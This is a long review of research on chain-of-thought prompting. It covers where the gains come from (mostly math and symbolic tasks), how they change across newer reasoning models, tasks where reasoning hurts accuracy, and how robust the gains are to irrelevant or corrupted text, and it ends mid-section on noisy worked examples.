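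In one rewritten example, the task is to evaluate "not ( ( not not True ) )". The reasoning relies on a false rule that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". Applying the rule a second time cancels the first mistake and gives the correct answer, False. Another example includes the incorrect conclusion that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today must be 11/12/2018.

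Valid examples gave the best average score over the 23 tasks. Invalid ones scored slightly lower, and both beat asking for the answer alone. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote each invalid example once and did not try to improve it. They also found mistakes in at least three of the CoT prompts originally released with BBH, which the prompt writers confirmed. One prompt changed −41 to −61 partway through a calculation and still reached the right product, 123.

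The experiment also reproduced the original BBH gain. Its scores for valid CoT and answer-only prompting closely matched the published ones on every task except word sorting. This is a narrow replication because it used a model and questions from the original study.

Reasoning may still make a difference. Schaeffer and colleagues scored only the final answers, so Codex's reasoning on the new questions may have been correct despite the bad examples. The examples also kept useful features, such as a correct reminder of the order of operations, work set out in stages and a consistent way of stating the answer. In Wei and colleagues' earlier experiments, a row of dots brought no gain, which suggests that writing out steps does contribute something. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only Codex, and other models might follow bad examples more closely.

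The finding weakens one argument for carry-over. If examples taught the model a valid way to solve a type of problem, we would have some reason to expect the same benefit wherever that type of problem came up. But any part of the gain that comes from the layout of the examples may depend on features of the benchmark, such as short answers in a fixed form. The gain also depends on the kind of task. Most of Codex's average gain came from algorithmic tasks, and it improved little or got worse on many language tasks. Sprague and colleagues' meta-analysis of CoT examined this division on a much larger scale.

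### From prompted to built-in reasoning

Using a new model changes the experiment even if the questions stay the same. In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Three were reasoning models. One prompt demanded an answer without any explanation or thinking, another added "Think step by step", and a third let the model respond as it liked.

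They ran every question 25 times under each condition. Repetition reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's output, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly, 25 tries per question cut the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) to 36% of its value with one try, and more tries can't bring it below a third.

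CoT improved the average accuracy of the models without built-in reasoning, compared with direct answers. The gain was 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but only 4.4% and not significant for GPT-4o-mini. Many of the models also wrote out their reasoning when the prompt didn't restrict how they responded. This helps to reconcile the result with that of Vaugrante and colleagues, since CoT can improve on a forced immediate answer but often adds little to a model's normal behavior.

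Meincke and colleagues also counted how many questions each model got right in all 25 runs, which an average score doesn't show. CoT raised this figure by 10.1% for Sonnet 3.5 and made no significant difference for GPT-4o, but it lowered the figure for the other three models without built-in reasoning, including by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompt helped with hard questions but introduced occasional mistakes on easy ones.

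An invented case shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong. With CoT, it gets each of the first 50 right 24 times out of 25 and each of the other 50 right 10 times out of 25. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 68%, but the number of questions it always gets right falls from 50 to zero. A person who asks once and can check the answer may welcome the change, but it could be worse for an office that runs the same prompt on thousands of routine forms.

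The reasoning models gained little, if anything, from CoT. It raised accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their responses also took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds more. The models without built-in reasoning took 35% to 600% longer than when answering directly, but their accuracy improved.

GPQA is a single benchmark. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, about 4,300 in all, on subjects including medicine, physics and industrial sensors. They tested the prompts under identical conditions and read off the answers the same way each time. The baseline asked only for the letter of the answer.

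CoT raised the average accuracy of the eight models run without built-in reasoning by 4.41 points, from 48.27% to 52.68%. Four other, more elaborate prompts that also asked for reasoning raised it by 3.92 to 4.69 points, and the differences among the five prompts were not significant. One of the four added an expert role and did no better than plain CoT, which is hard to reconcile with the large benefits Khan and colleagues reported for such roles. Repeating the prompt did not improve accuracy, although Leviathan and colleagues had found that it helped in most of their tests.

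For four open-weight models that reason by themselves, none of the reasoning prompts changed the average by more than 0.51 points. Switching on a model's own reasoning had a larger effect, adding 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The gain of about four points is the best evidence that some benefit from CoT repeats across models and subjects. It is about a tenth of the largest early gains, although those came from math problems and much weaker models. The statistics make it look somewhat more certain than it is. Preet and colleagues report a probability below one in a million that the gain arose by chance, but they treat the 80 pairings of eight models with ten datasets as separate observations. Each dataset appears eight times, and different models' results on the same questions tend to be correlated. How far the gain extends to a new dataset depends mostly on how much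 it varies among the ten.

Preet and colleagues tested the commercial reasoning models only with the direct prompt, because they couldn't keep all of those services' settings fixed across prompting techniques. Their results on GPT-5.4 therefore show the value of its built-in reasoning but not whether a CoT prompt adds to it.

### Functions from real software projects

Programming tasks can be a test closer to real work, because they can come from actual projects and a computer can still check the results. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) used 221 Python functions from projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model had to write each function from a description of what it should do, and its code counted as correct if it passed the function's tests. Most of the functions were not self-contained,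 and 144 relied on code elsewhere in the same project.

The researchers tested five additions to the description: two examples of inputs and outputs, a CoT instruction, the role of a careful software developer, a list of available code packages, and the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs). They tried all 32 combinations three times each on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and a Mistral model.

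Across all 32 combinations, GPT-4o scored lowest with CoT alone (47.1%) and highest with the signature and examples together (57.5%). The signature significantly improved all three models, and the examples improved two of them. CoT, the role and the list of packages had no significant effect on correctness in any model.

One of the tasks suggests why. Its description, "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format", doesn't specify the format. An example showed that 4523 and 3600 should become "01:15:23+01:00", and the signature showed that the second input was an optional time zone. Careful reasoning could not have recovered those details from the description. In this setting the useful additions were mostly missing facts, which an instruction to reason doesn't supply.

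In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) partly repeated the experiment to see how the gains change from one version of a model to the next. They kept 218 of the functions, then dropped 23 because of unusable responses, leaving 195. Besides examples and CoT, they tested contrastive CoT, which shows the model correct examples together with deliberately wrong explanations.

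GPT-4o appeared in both studies, so its results show how well a gain repeats with the same model and the same functions. Examples added about 4 points in the original data for these 195 functions, but only about 1 in the repetition. Scores were also 6.5 points lower on average in the repetition. CoT scored slightly below the plain description both times.

Rudyk and colleagues report changes mostly as percentages of the baseline. Their counts of passed functions, averaged over three runs, give these gains in points:

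| Model | Examples | CoT | Contrastive CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the benefit of prompting techniques changes differently in each model family as new versions appear. They argue that newer GPT models need these techniques less, while Qwen models continue to benefit substantially from examples. Measured in points, the evidence for the claim about Qwen looks thin. Examples slightly lowered Qwen2's score and raised Qwen2.5's by fewer than two functions out of 195.

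The differences between versions are small compared with the uncertainty. With 195 functions and scores around 40%, the difference between two gains has a margin of error of about 14 points if all four scores are independent. Pairing the scores by function would narrow the margin, perhaps by half or more, but the largest change in the table is about 5 points, for CoT in the Mistral models. That pair is also a poor test of how gains change in newer models, because Mistral Large has roughly 17 times as many parameters as Mistral 7B. CoT did not help five of the six models, which agrees with Khojah and colleagues, and this pattern is better supported than any trend within a model family.

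The two studies are among the few that measure prompting gains on material from real projects, though the conditions were still controlled. Khojah and colleagues stripped the descriptions of everything except the function's purpose, and every function came with tests that defined success. The results also provide little evidence about documents that lack such tests, like clinical notes.

### Older techniques against one prompt on a newer model

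Many software engineering techniques go well beyond the wording of a prompt and combine several models or programs. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked whether such systems are still worth building after a new model comes out. They took 35 papers from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) that each introduced a technique based on a language model. For each paper, they had a model write a single prompt from the paper's text and a few sample inputs and outputs. They ran each prompt, without tools or refinement, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the papers had used.

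The single prompt beat the original technique outright in 13 of 35 cases, or 37%. In another nine it won on some datasets or measures and lost on others, which brings the share of full or partial wins to 63%. The original technique won clearly in the remaining 13. These numbers are approximate because the researchers spent at most $15 on each paper, which covered the full dataset for only 15 papers.

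The prompt most easily replaced techniques that generate several candidate solutions and select one, beating all three. It also beat five of the nine that break a problem into explicit reasoning stages. These two groups closely resemble self-consistency and least-to-most prompting, respectively. The prompt lost to four of the five techniques built on specialized rules or procedures for one domain, and it won outright against only one of the eight that supply extra information about a project. In Khojah and colleagues' results, too, the additions that helped were facts the model didn't have.

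The experiment changed the model and removed the technique at the same time, so the 37% can't be read as the share of techniques that have stopped working. One paper's technique, which uses a small language model to judge candidate programs, had scored 61.90% on a set of Java problems, and the single prompt on Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.85%. Finding the technique's gain on the newer model would require running it on Sonnet 4.6 as well and subtracting 78.85% from its score, which might be 79% or 95%. The comparison does show that a newer model with a single prompt can outscore an older one with an elaborate technique, which is useful to know when choosing between them.

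Some of the newer model's advantage may also come from having seen the questions in training. The single prompt did especially well on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that has been public since 2021. Salsabil and colleagues say they cannot tell how much this affected the comparison, because the older models had probably seen those problems too.

They did make one comparison on the same model, Sonnet 4.6. A second version of each prompt also described the steps of the original technique and asked the model to follow them in its reasoning. The longer version was better for 12 papers, worse for 14 and mixed for nine, and it cost about 15% more to run. The model could not carry out steps that need a program analyzer or test results, so this was not a full test of techniques that rely on them. The comparison is fairer for techniques that consist only of advice on how to reason, and the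 longer prompt had no clear advantage for those either.

Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, is the newest model on which any of these studies compares prompts. None of them tests whether prompting methods still produce gains on the models released in late 2026.

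## Which kinds of reasoning the gains come from

Prompting gains that repeat across studies can still come mostly from one kind of question. Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than a thousand published comparisons and ran new experiments. They found that most of the benefit of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting came from mathematics, logic and other problems that a computer program could in principle solve.

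### Symbolic and soft reasoning

Sprague and colleagues count a problem as symbolic if it belongs to a natural formal system that people agree on. "12 × 4" is symbolic because arithmetic settles both what it means and how to work it out. In their notation, a function *f* turns the question *q* into a symbolic expression *S*, and a solver gets the answer from that expression alone:

*S* = *f*(*q*), answer = solve(*S*)

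Soft reasoning rests on common sense, language or judgment. For example, a question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, asks where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall. A programmer could perhaps derive this by simulating cups and rivers, but there is no standard way to do so.

Some problems mix the two. The murder mysteries in a benchmark called MuSR follow a hidden rule:

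motive(*X*) and means(*X*) and opportunity(*X*) → murderer(*X*)

A reader who knows which suspect had the means, motive and opportunity can apply the rule at once, but the story doesn't state who had them. If the victim died of a knife wound and one suspect is a chef, the reader has to infer that the chef had the means, and no formal system supplies that step.

### Published comparisons and new experiments

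Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three machine learning and language processing conferences held in 2024. Of these, 110 reported results for the same model on the same dataset with both CoT and a direct answer, which gave 1,218 comparisons over 264 datasets. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without looking at model performance.

CoT added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. All other categories together averaged 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues do not regard the 0.7-point difference as a success for CoT, because it used more computation.

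Published results may be a biased sample, because researchers are probably more likely to report a comparison in which their prompt helped. The new experiments avoid this problem. They covered 20 datasets and 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, and the pattern was the same:

| Kind of reasoning | Direct answer | CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
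| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

(Their "soft" category is narrower than the term as used here, which also covers common sense.)

Differences in starting scores don't explain the pattern, even though lower scores leave more room for improvement. CoT removed about 36% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 20% in the symbolic category and only 5% in the soft one, although the soft datasets also had plenty of wrong answers to fix. The average for mathematics may be too low because it includes GPQA, the set of PhD-level science questions. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on GPQA with either prompt, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so this dataset had little chance of showing a gain.

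CoT raised the average score over the 14 models by about 15 points on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) but by about 2 points on WinoGrande, where ten models improved and four got worse. One of the larger gains on WinoGrande, 6.4 points for the small Qwen 2 model, is partly due to formatting. The scoring program could not read 5.1% of the model's direct answers, compared with 0.3% of its CoT answers.

CoT sometimes helps with soft reasoning. Sprague and colleagues tested 182 pairs of model and dataset in the knowledge, soft and commonsense categories. They lowered the threshold for significance to 0.00027, so that even one false alarm among all 182 was unlikely, and 59 pairs still showed a significant gain. Of these, 26 came from MMLU and MMLU Pro, two multiple-choice tests that cover many academic and professional subjects. Another ten came from StrategyQA, whose questions were designed to need several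 steps, and six from MuSR.

The MMLU gains came mostly from math. Sprague and colleagues found that cases with an equals sign in the question or the model's response accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. On the rest, CoT and direct answers were almost equally accurate. Business was among the subjects that improved, because its questions often involve calculations with money.

The equals sign is better for explaining where chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting helped than for predicting where it will help. A question could count as mathematical because the model wrote an equation while answering it, which nobody could know from the question alone. For questions without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when CoT would help.

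### Planning and execution

To find out why symbolic problems benefit, Sprague and colleagues divided the work into two stages. Planning turns the question into a formal specification, and execution carries it out. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Courtney says an audience had 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to write 48 = 1.2 × *n*, where *n* is the actual number, and the execution is to divide 48 by 1.2, which gives 40. Taking 20% off 48 would be a planning mistake, even if the subtraction were correct.

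The researchers compared five ways of answering such questions:

- The model answers directly.
- The model uses ordinary CoT.
- The model writes a plan as a short program or a set of logical statements, then states the answer at once.
- The model writes the same kind of plan, then works through it step by step.
- The model writes a plan, and separate software executes it.

Having a plan often accounted for little of the gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Models needed to work through the steps to do well, especially in mathematics, but using a symbolic solver for those steps usually worked better still. Sprague and colleagues conclude that CoT is a "poor (but universal)" approximation to such a solver.

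Results on GSM8K-Hard, a variant of GSM8K with larger numbers, support this explanation. The larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing the plan for solving each problem. Averaged over the 14 models, the gain from CoT was about 52 points on GSM8K and 31 on GSM8K-Hard. Writing out the steps still helped a great deal, but models made more mistakes in the steps, whereas larger numbers would make little difference to a calculator.

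This also explains why prompting helps so little on commonsense questions. If a question depends on a fact about waterfalls, writing more won't supply that fact, and a model that already knows it has no steps left to carry out. StrategyQA questions take several steps, but each is simple to carry out, so the gains there are modest.

### Big gains on BIG-Bench Hard and uneven ones on its successor

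BBH consists largely of problems that require executing a procedure. A program could evaluate its true-or-false expressions or sort its lists of words. Even its spatial task, which asks whether a set of directions leads back to the start, can be solved by counting steps. Sprague and colleagues classed BBH as a mixed dataset in their review, and it had the largest gain of any dataset they had not classed as mathematical, symbolic or logical. Given the kind of problems it contains, that gain is consistent with their finding that prompting helps mainly with those three kinds of reasoning.

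The same contrast appears in newer models that can switch their built-in reasoning on and off. *ThinkJev* (2026) reports these results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model:

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70.6 | 94.8 | 24.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.9 | 82.9 | 26.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.7 | 85.5 | 24.8 |
| BANKING77 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 1.4 |

In BANKING77, the closest of the four to ordinary office work, the model has to sort customers' messages to a bank by what the customer wants. Reasoning removed about 82% of the errors on BBH but only 9% of those on BANKING77. This was the model's trained reasoning, not a CoT prompt, but it suggests that the benefit of reasoning still depends on the kind of task in reasoning models.

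However, reasoning does not always help on symbolic tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list, which have exact answers and need no common sense. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with its reasoning off and 0.819 with it on, and unreadable answers do not explain the drop. Reasoning made no difference for Gemma 4 31B. When a model can already do a simple operation directly, writing about it at length may only add chances to make mistakes.

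BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), the 2025 successor to BBH, has a wider mix of tasks. Kazemi and colleagues gave scores for each one, including these for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model:

| BBEH task | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 6.5 | 90 | +83.5 |
| Causal understanding | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Sarcasm | 38.5 | 24 | −14.5 |

Counting objects in a long list is almost entirely execution, since the model must keep a running total without losing its place. Judging what caused an event or whether a remark is sarcastic depends much more on how people ordinarily think and talk. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports that nearly every BBEH task has 200 problems. With that many problems, the difference between two scores near those for sarcasm has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain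 the fall.

These figures compare two models rather than two prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in training and probably in size, and a smaller model might be worse at sarcasm because it has learned less about conversation.

BBEH scores have risen considerably since then. Kazemi and colleagues' best reasoning model averaged 54.2% across tasks in 2025. Gemma 4 31B, from spring 2026, scored 74.4%, and a 12-billion-parameter version scored 53.0%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card. The 44.8% sometimes cited for 2025 is not comparable because it is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. Current models should be able to exceed 74.4%. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ranked Gemma 4 31B slightly behind Qwen3.5 27B overall in April, and much stronger models have come out since.

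Google DeepMind reports only the average, so it is unclear whether the sarcasm and causal tasks improved along with counting. Low scores also depend on whether the scoring program can find an answer to mark, as well as on reasoning. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports 7.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the program found no answer in 42.9% of that model's responses.

### Tasks on which reasoning makes answers worse

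Most of the evidence so far concerns tasks where CoT helps or makes no difference. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where it hurts performance. Psychologists have found several tasks that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu and colleagues predicted that CoT would hurt models on the same tasks if the cause of the human difficulty also applied to models. They chose six tasks and expected CoT to lower performance on three.

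The first of these three uses an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules for building strings of letters. The model sees 15 strings that follow the rules and decides whether a new string does too. People often learn to recognize such strings without being able to state the rules. Across 4,400 problems, CoT lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, where chance is 50%. Seven of the eight models tested with both prompts did significantly worse with CoT, though some by only about 2 points. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.8 points higher with CoT.

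Liu and colleagues highlight a larger loss of 36.3 points, but that is the gap between two models, GPT-4o answering directly and the reasoning model o1-preview. It also comes from a subset of 440 problems on which GPT-4o scored an unusually high 94.0%. The 23.1-point fall for GPT-4o alone is better evidence about CoT.

This result suggests that not all symbolic tasks benefit. An artificial grammar is a formal system, and a program given the rules could check any string, but the model would first have to infer them from 15 examples. If it writes down a wrong guess, that guess may outweigh a correct overall impression.

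In the second task, the model sees a face and has to pick the same person out of five other pictures. Liu and colleagues generated the faces to share features such as hair color and age group, so a verbal description was useless for telling them apart. All six models scored lower with CoT, five of them significantly. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. Even without CoT, two of the six scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

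The third task is the most suggestive for office work. The model has to learn which of two labels belongs to each of ten vehicles. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle also has a unique color. The model labels the whole list repeatedly, and its earlier guesses and the corrections stay in the prompt, so after one pass it could simply look up every answer. Liu and colleagues counted the passes each model needed to get the whole list right, up to a limit of 15:

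| Model | Direct answer | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With CoT, GPT-4o stayed at about eight correct labels out of ten, which is what the 80% rule would give. Writing out its reasoning seems to have led the model to apply a simple general rule over the exceptions it had already been shown. Many workplaces have similar lists, such as one of customers who get a discount that no policy explains.

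On the other three tasks the parallel with people failed, as Liu and colleagues had expected:

- **Logical inconsistency.** People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Most models were close to guessing on this task without CoT, so they had little to lose. CoT raised GPT-4o from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements. But it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best direct score, from 73.2% to 68.2%.
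- **Tilting cups.** People judge better at what angle water will reach the rim of a cup if they imagine tilting it than if they reason in words. Models have no such experience of movement to draw on, and CoT made no significant difference to any of the five tested.
- **Choosing an apartment.** People who hear dozens of facts about four apartments choose worse after deliberating, probably because they can't remember everything. A model has all the facts in its prompt. When the best apartment was clearly ahead, CoT raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 81% to 95% and GPT-4o from 80% to 87%. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20% because it often failed to give an answer.

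The psychological comparison can help identify tasks where reasoning may hurt models, but it doesn't show how common those tasks are. Liu and colleagues selected all six tasks because deliberation hurts people on them, and they acknowledge that such tasks are not a representative sample. They also had to adapt the tasks for models, and say the changes may have removed the effect in the last three. Their 2024 version reports no negative effects on those three, but the published version by Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) describes the effects there as mixed, which better fits the losses for Gemini and Llama.

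Results on soft reasoning are just as uneven with newer models. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped on commonsense questions about what a speaker means socially, since the model could reconsider an overly literal reading. It hurt on simple physics questions, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer about what other people believe or intend. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced these failures, so length was probably part of the cause, though harder questions could also lead to both longer reasoning and more failures.

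### Whether real work is mostly soft

These results give good support to the claim that, on average, CoT helps mainly with symbolic problems. CoT would therefore add little in practice if most real tasks are soft, but these studies offer hardly any evidence that they are, because none measured how often people's work calls for each kind of reasoning. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains in which extra reasoning brings little or no benefit, but a count of domains doesn't show how much of people's work they account for.

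The conclusion is also sensitive to small amounts of calculation. Suppose that 95% of an office's questions are soft and 5% are mathematical, and that Sprague and colleagues' average gains apply to both:

0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 27.6 = 3.3 points

Mathematical questions contribute 1.4 of those points, although they make up only 5% of the questions. If they made up 20%, the average gain would be 7.1 points. An average gain of 3 points may not justify using CoT on every question, but someone who could identify the mathematical questions beforehand would get about 40% of that gain by using CoT only on those.

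Real-world tasks also often mix several kinds of reasoning. An insurance claim may require a judgment about what happened, then a rule about what the policy covers, then a calculation. MuSR's murder mysteries similarly require soft inferences and then a fixed rule. CoT improved results on them for at least 13 of the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested, with an average gain of about 10 points among those 13. The apartment task resembles a purchasing decision, and CoT improved results on it in most cases too. Sorting tasks by subject, such as law or housing, would miss the calculation they involve.

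One of the ten largest gains outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic came from a set of legal argument questions on civil procedure, the rules for conducting lawsuits. Sprague and colleagues classed the set as answering questions about a given text, but note that it also requires substantial reasoning. They explain another exception, a set of questions about moral scenarios, in a similar way, because each question requires two separate judgments that the model must combine.

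This kind of explanation risks being circular, because no result could count against it if every soft task that benefits is later judged to be partly symbolic. Sprague and colleagues limit the problem by fixing the categories before comparing results and leaving the exceptions in the averages. They also acknowledge some exceptions that don't fit the explanation, including a dataset for rating dialogues and the task of asking a model how confident it is. Someone deciding whether to use CoT on contracts would still need to test it, because the label "soft" is not a reliable enough guide to whether it will help.

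The civil procedure result may not extend to other legal tasks. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that models with built-in reasoning did well at coding but showed no comparable advantage on Arabic legal and medical questions. This is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the comparison is between different models.

Telling a model to reason may not be enough for work that involves following rules. In another MuSR task, the model has to allocate people to jobs. Sprague and colleagues tested nine models on this task both with and without a worked example. Without the example, CoT lowered the average score by about 5 points. When the prompts with and without CoT both included the example, CoT raised the average by about 10 points. They suggest that the final step was hard to follow from the instructions and clearer in the example. An office with its own procedure for allocating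 staff would probably have to show the model that procedure before CoT helped much.

When a task involves a calculation, many workplaces can have a model write a formula or short program and let a computer run it. This beat CoT in most of Sprague and colleagues' tests, so where it is an option, CoT's gain over a direct answer overstates CoT's value. However, the software only executes a plan, and a person or model still has to extract the right numbers from a document such as a claim form.

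Much office work produces a piece of writing. Sprague and colleagues included one test with free-form responses, BiGGen Bench, in which another language model grades each response from 1 to 5. They asked the models to plan each response before writing it and gave the grader only the final text. The share of responses that scored at least 4 rose by less than one percentage point on average. It rose by 12 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell by 24 for the small Qwen 2 model.

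## Irrelevant and corrupted text

A prompting method can suit the reasoning that a task needs and still stop helping when the input is noisy. Noise leaves the right answer unchanged, so if *q* is a clean question and *q′* is the same question with irrelevant, wrong or garbled text, then

answer(*q′*) = answer(*q*)

and the same answer key works for both.

Few experiments with noise measure gains from prompting as well as drops in accuracy, and their results are mixed. Majority voting and least-to-most prompting held up well when a math problem contained an irrelevant sentence. On one task, worked examples no longer helped once they contained enough false steps.

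### Irrelevant sentences in the question

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K. For example, a problem that asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides also gives the distance her neighbor rides to the bus station. The researchers varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentences and checked by hand that the answers stayed the same. The resulting dataset, GSM-IC (grade-school math with irrelevant context), has 58,052 problems, and they tested models on 4,000 of them.

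Their main prompts contained a single worked example. Self-consistency took a majority vote over 20 answers, and one version of the chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt added "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." These are the scores for Codex, with each method's gain over a simpler one:

| Method | Clean | Noisy | Compared with | Gain, clean | Gain, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
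| CoT | 95.0 | 72.4 | | | |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | CoT | −1.0 | +5.1 |
| CoT, self-consistency | 96.0 | 88.1 | CoT | +1.0 | +15.7 |
| Least-to-most, self-consistency | 99.0 | 93.4 | Least-to-most | +5.0 | +15.9 |
| CoT, "ignore" instruction | | 77.8 | CoT | | +5.4 |

Accuracy fell with every method on the noisy problems, but the gains grew. The clean scores exaggerate that growth because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompts could solve. CoT already scored 95.0 on the clean problems, so no method could add more than five points. On ordinary GSM8K problems, self-consistency had raised PaLM's score by 17.9 points, which is close to its gain on the noisy problems. The results are therefore more consistent with the gain carrying over to noisy problems than with noise enlarging it.

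The selection probably exaggerates the fall in accuracy too. Codex solved only about 60% of ordinary GSM8K problems with the same CoT prompt, so it may have only narrowly solved some of the selected ones, and any change in wording could have made it get those wrong.

Voting works here because a distractor misleads only some chains of thought. In one problem, a bar of soap lasts Maria two months, and the distractor is that her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. With least-to-most prompting, the model's first sub-question was how much Maria spends on soap every ten months, and the mistake carried into the rest of the answer. But for 99.7% of the noisy problems, at least one of the 20 answers was right. Voting still didn't make the model dependable. Each problem had about 40 noisy versions, and even the best method solved every version of only 45% of the problems.

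An instruction to ignore irrelevant details added 5.4 points for Codex and 2.9 for a version of GPT-3.5. Shi and colleagues also tested the instruction on clean GSM8K problems, where Codex's score went from 60.3 to 58.8, a difference too small to matter. The instruction seems useful mainly when there is something to ignore, so a clean benchmark would have given no reason to adopt it.

The gain from adding worked examples also failed to carry over to longer noisy problems. A prompt with four examples beat the one-example prompt by 6.0 points on ordinary GSM8K problems and by 4.4 points on noisy two-step problems, but it was 1.4 points behind on longer noisy ones. With the "ignore" instruction in both prompts, it was 5.4 points behind on the longer problems. Shi and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model follows the pattern of the examples too closely. This comparison is weaker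 evidence than the table because the clean and noisy problems were not the same ones.

They also tried football questions from DROP, a reading test whose passages naturally contain irrelevant details. Least-to-most prompting beat CoT by 6.0 points with Codex and 2.0 with GPT-3.5, and the instruction added between 1.0 and 2.6 points. There was no clean version of the passages for comparison.

Shi and colleagues did not test direct answering on GSM-IC, so their results don't show whether the most familiar gain, CoT's advantage over direct answering, holds on noisy problems. The nearest comparison is between a prompt with one worked example and "Let's think step by step". The worked example scored 51.0 points higher on clean problems and 43.4 points higher on noisy ones, so it kept most of its advantage.

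*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents GSM-DC, a benchmark designed to control how much noise a problem contains. Each problem starts as a diagram of quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of markets on a campus. A program picks out the steps that lead to the answer, attaches up to 15 quantities that the solution doesn't need, and turns everything into sentences.

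Six models attempted these problems with one fixed prompt of five worked examples. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen cut the share of solutions with every step right from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high.

Distractors did more harm on longer problems. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. A δ of 0.49 would make errors 3.8 times as common with fifteen distractors as with one, but the step scores above imply only 1.4 times, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Because the prompt never changed, GSM-DC measures accuracy and not the gain from any prompting method.

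### False steps in the worked examples

People who write prompts often copy their examples from old emails, forum posts or a model's earlier answers, which can contain mistakes. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) added noise to the examples but not to the questions.

One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The prompt contained three examples, each with eight correct steps and a correct answer. The researchers then inserted extra steps. Some were irrelevant, such as a list of the five oceans. Others were inaccurate, such as "5 + 9 = 14", which is true in ordinary arithmetic but makes no sense where the digit 9 doesn't exist. GPT-3.5 scored 7.2% with no examples, and this gives the gain from the examples at each level of noise:

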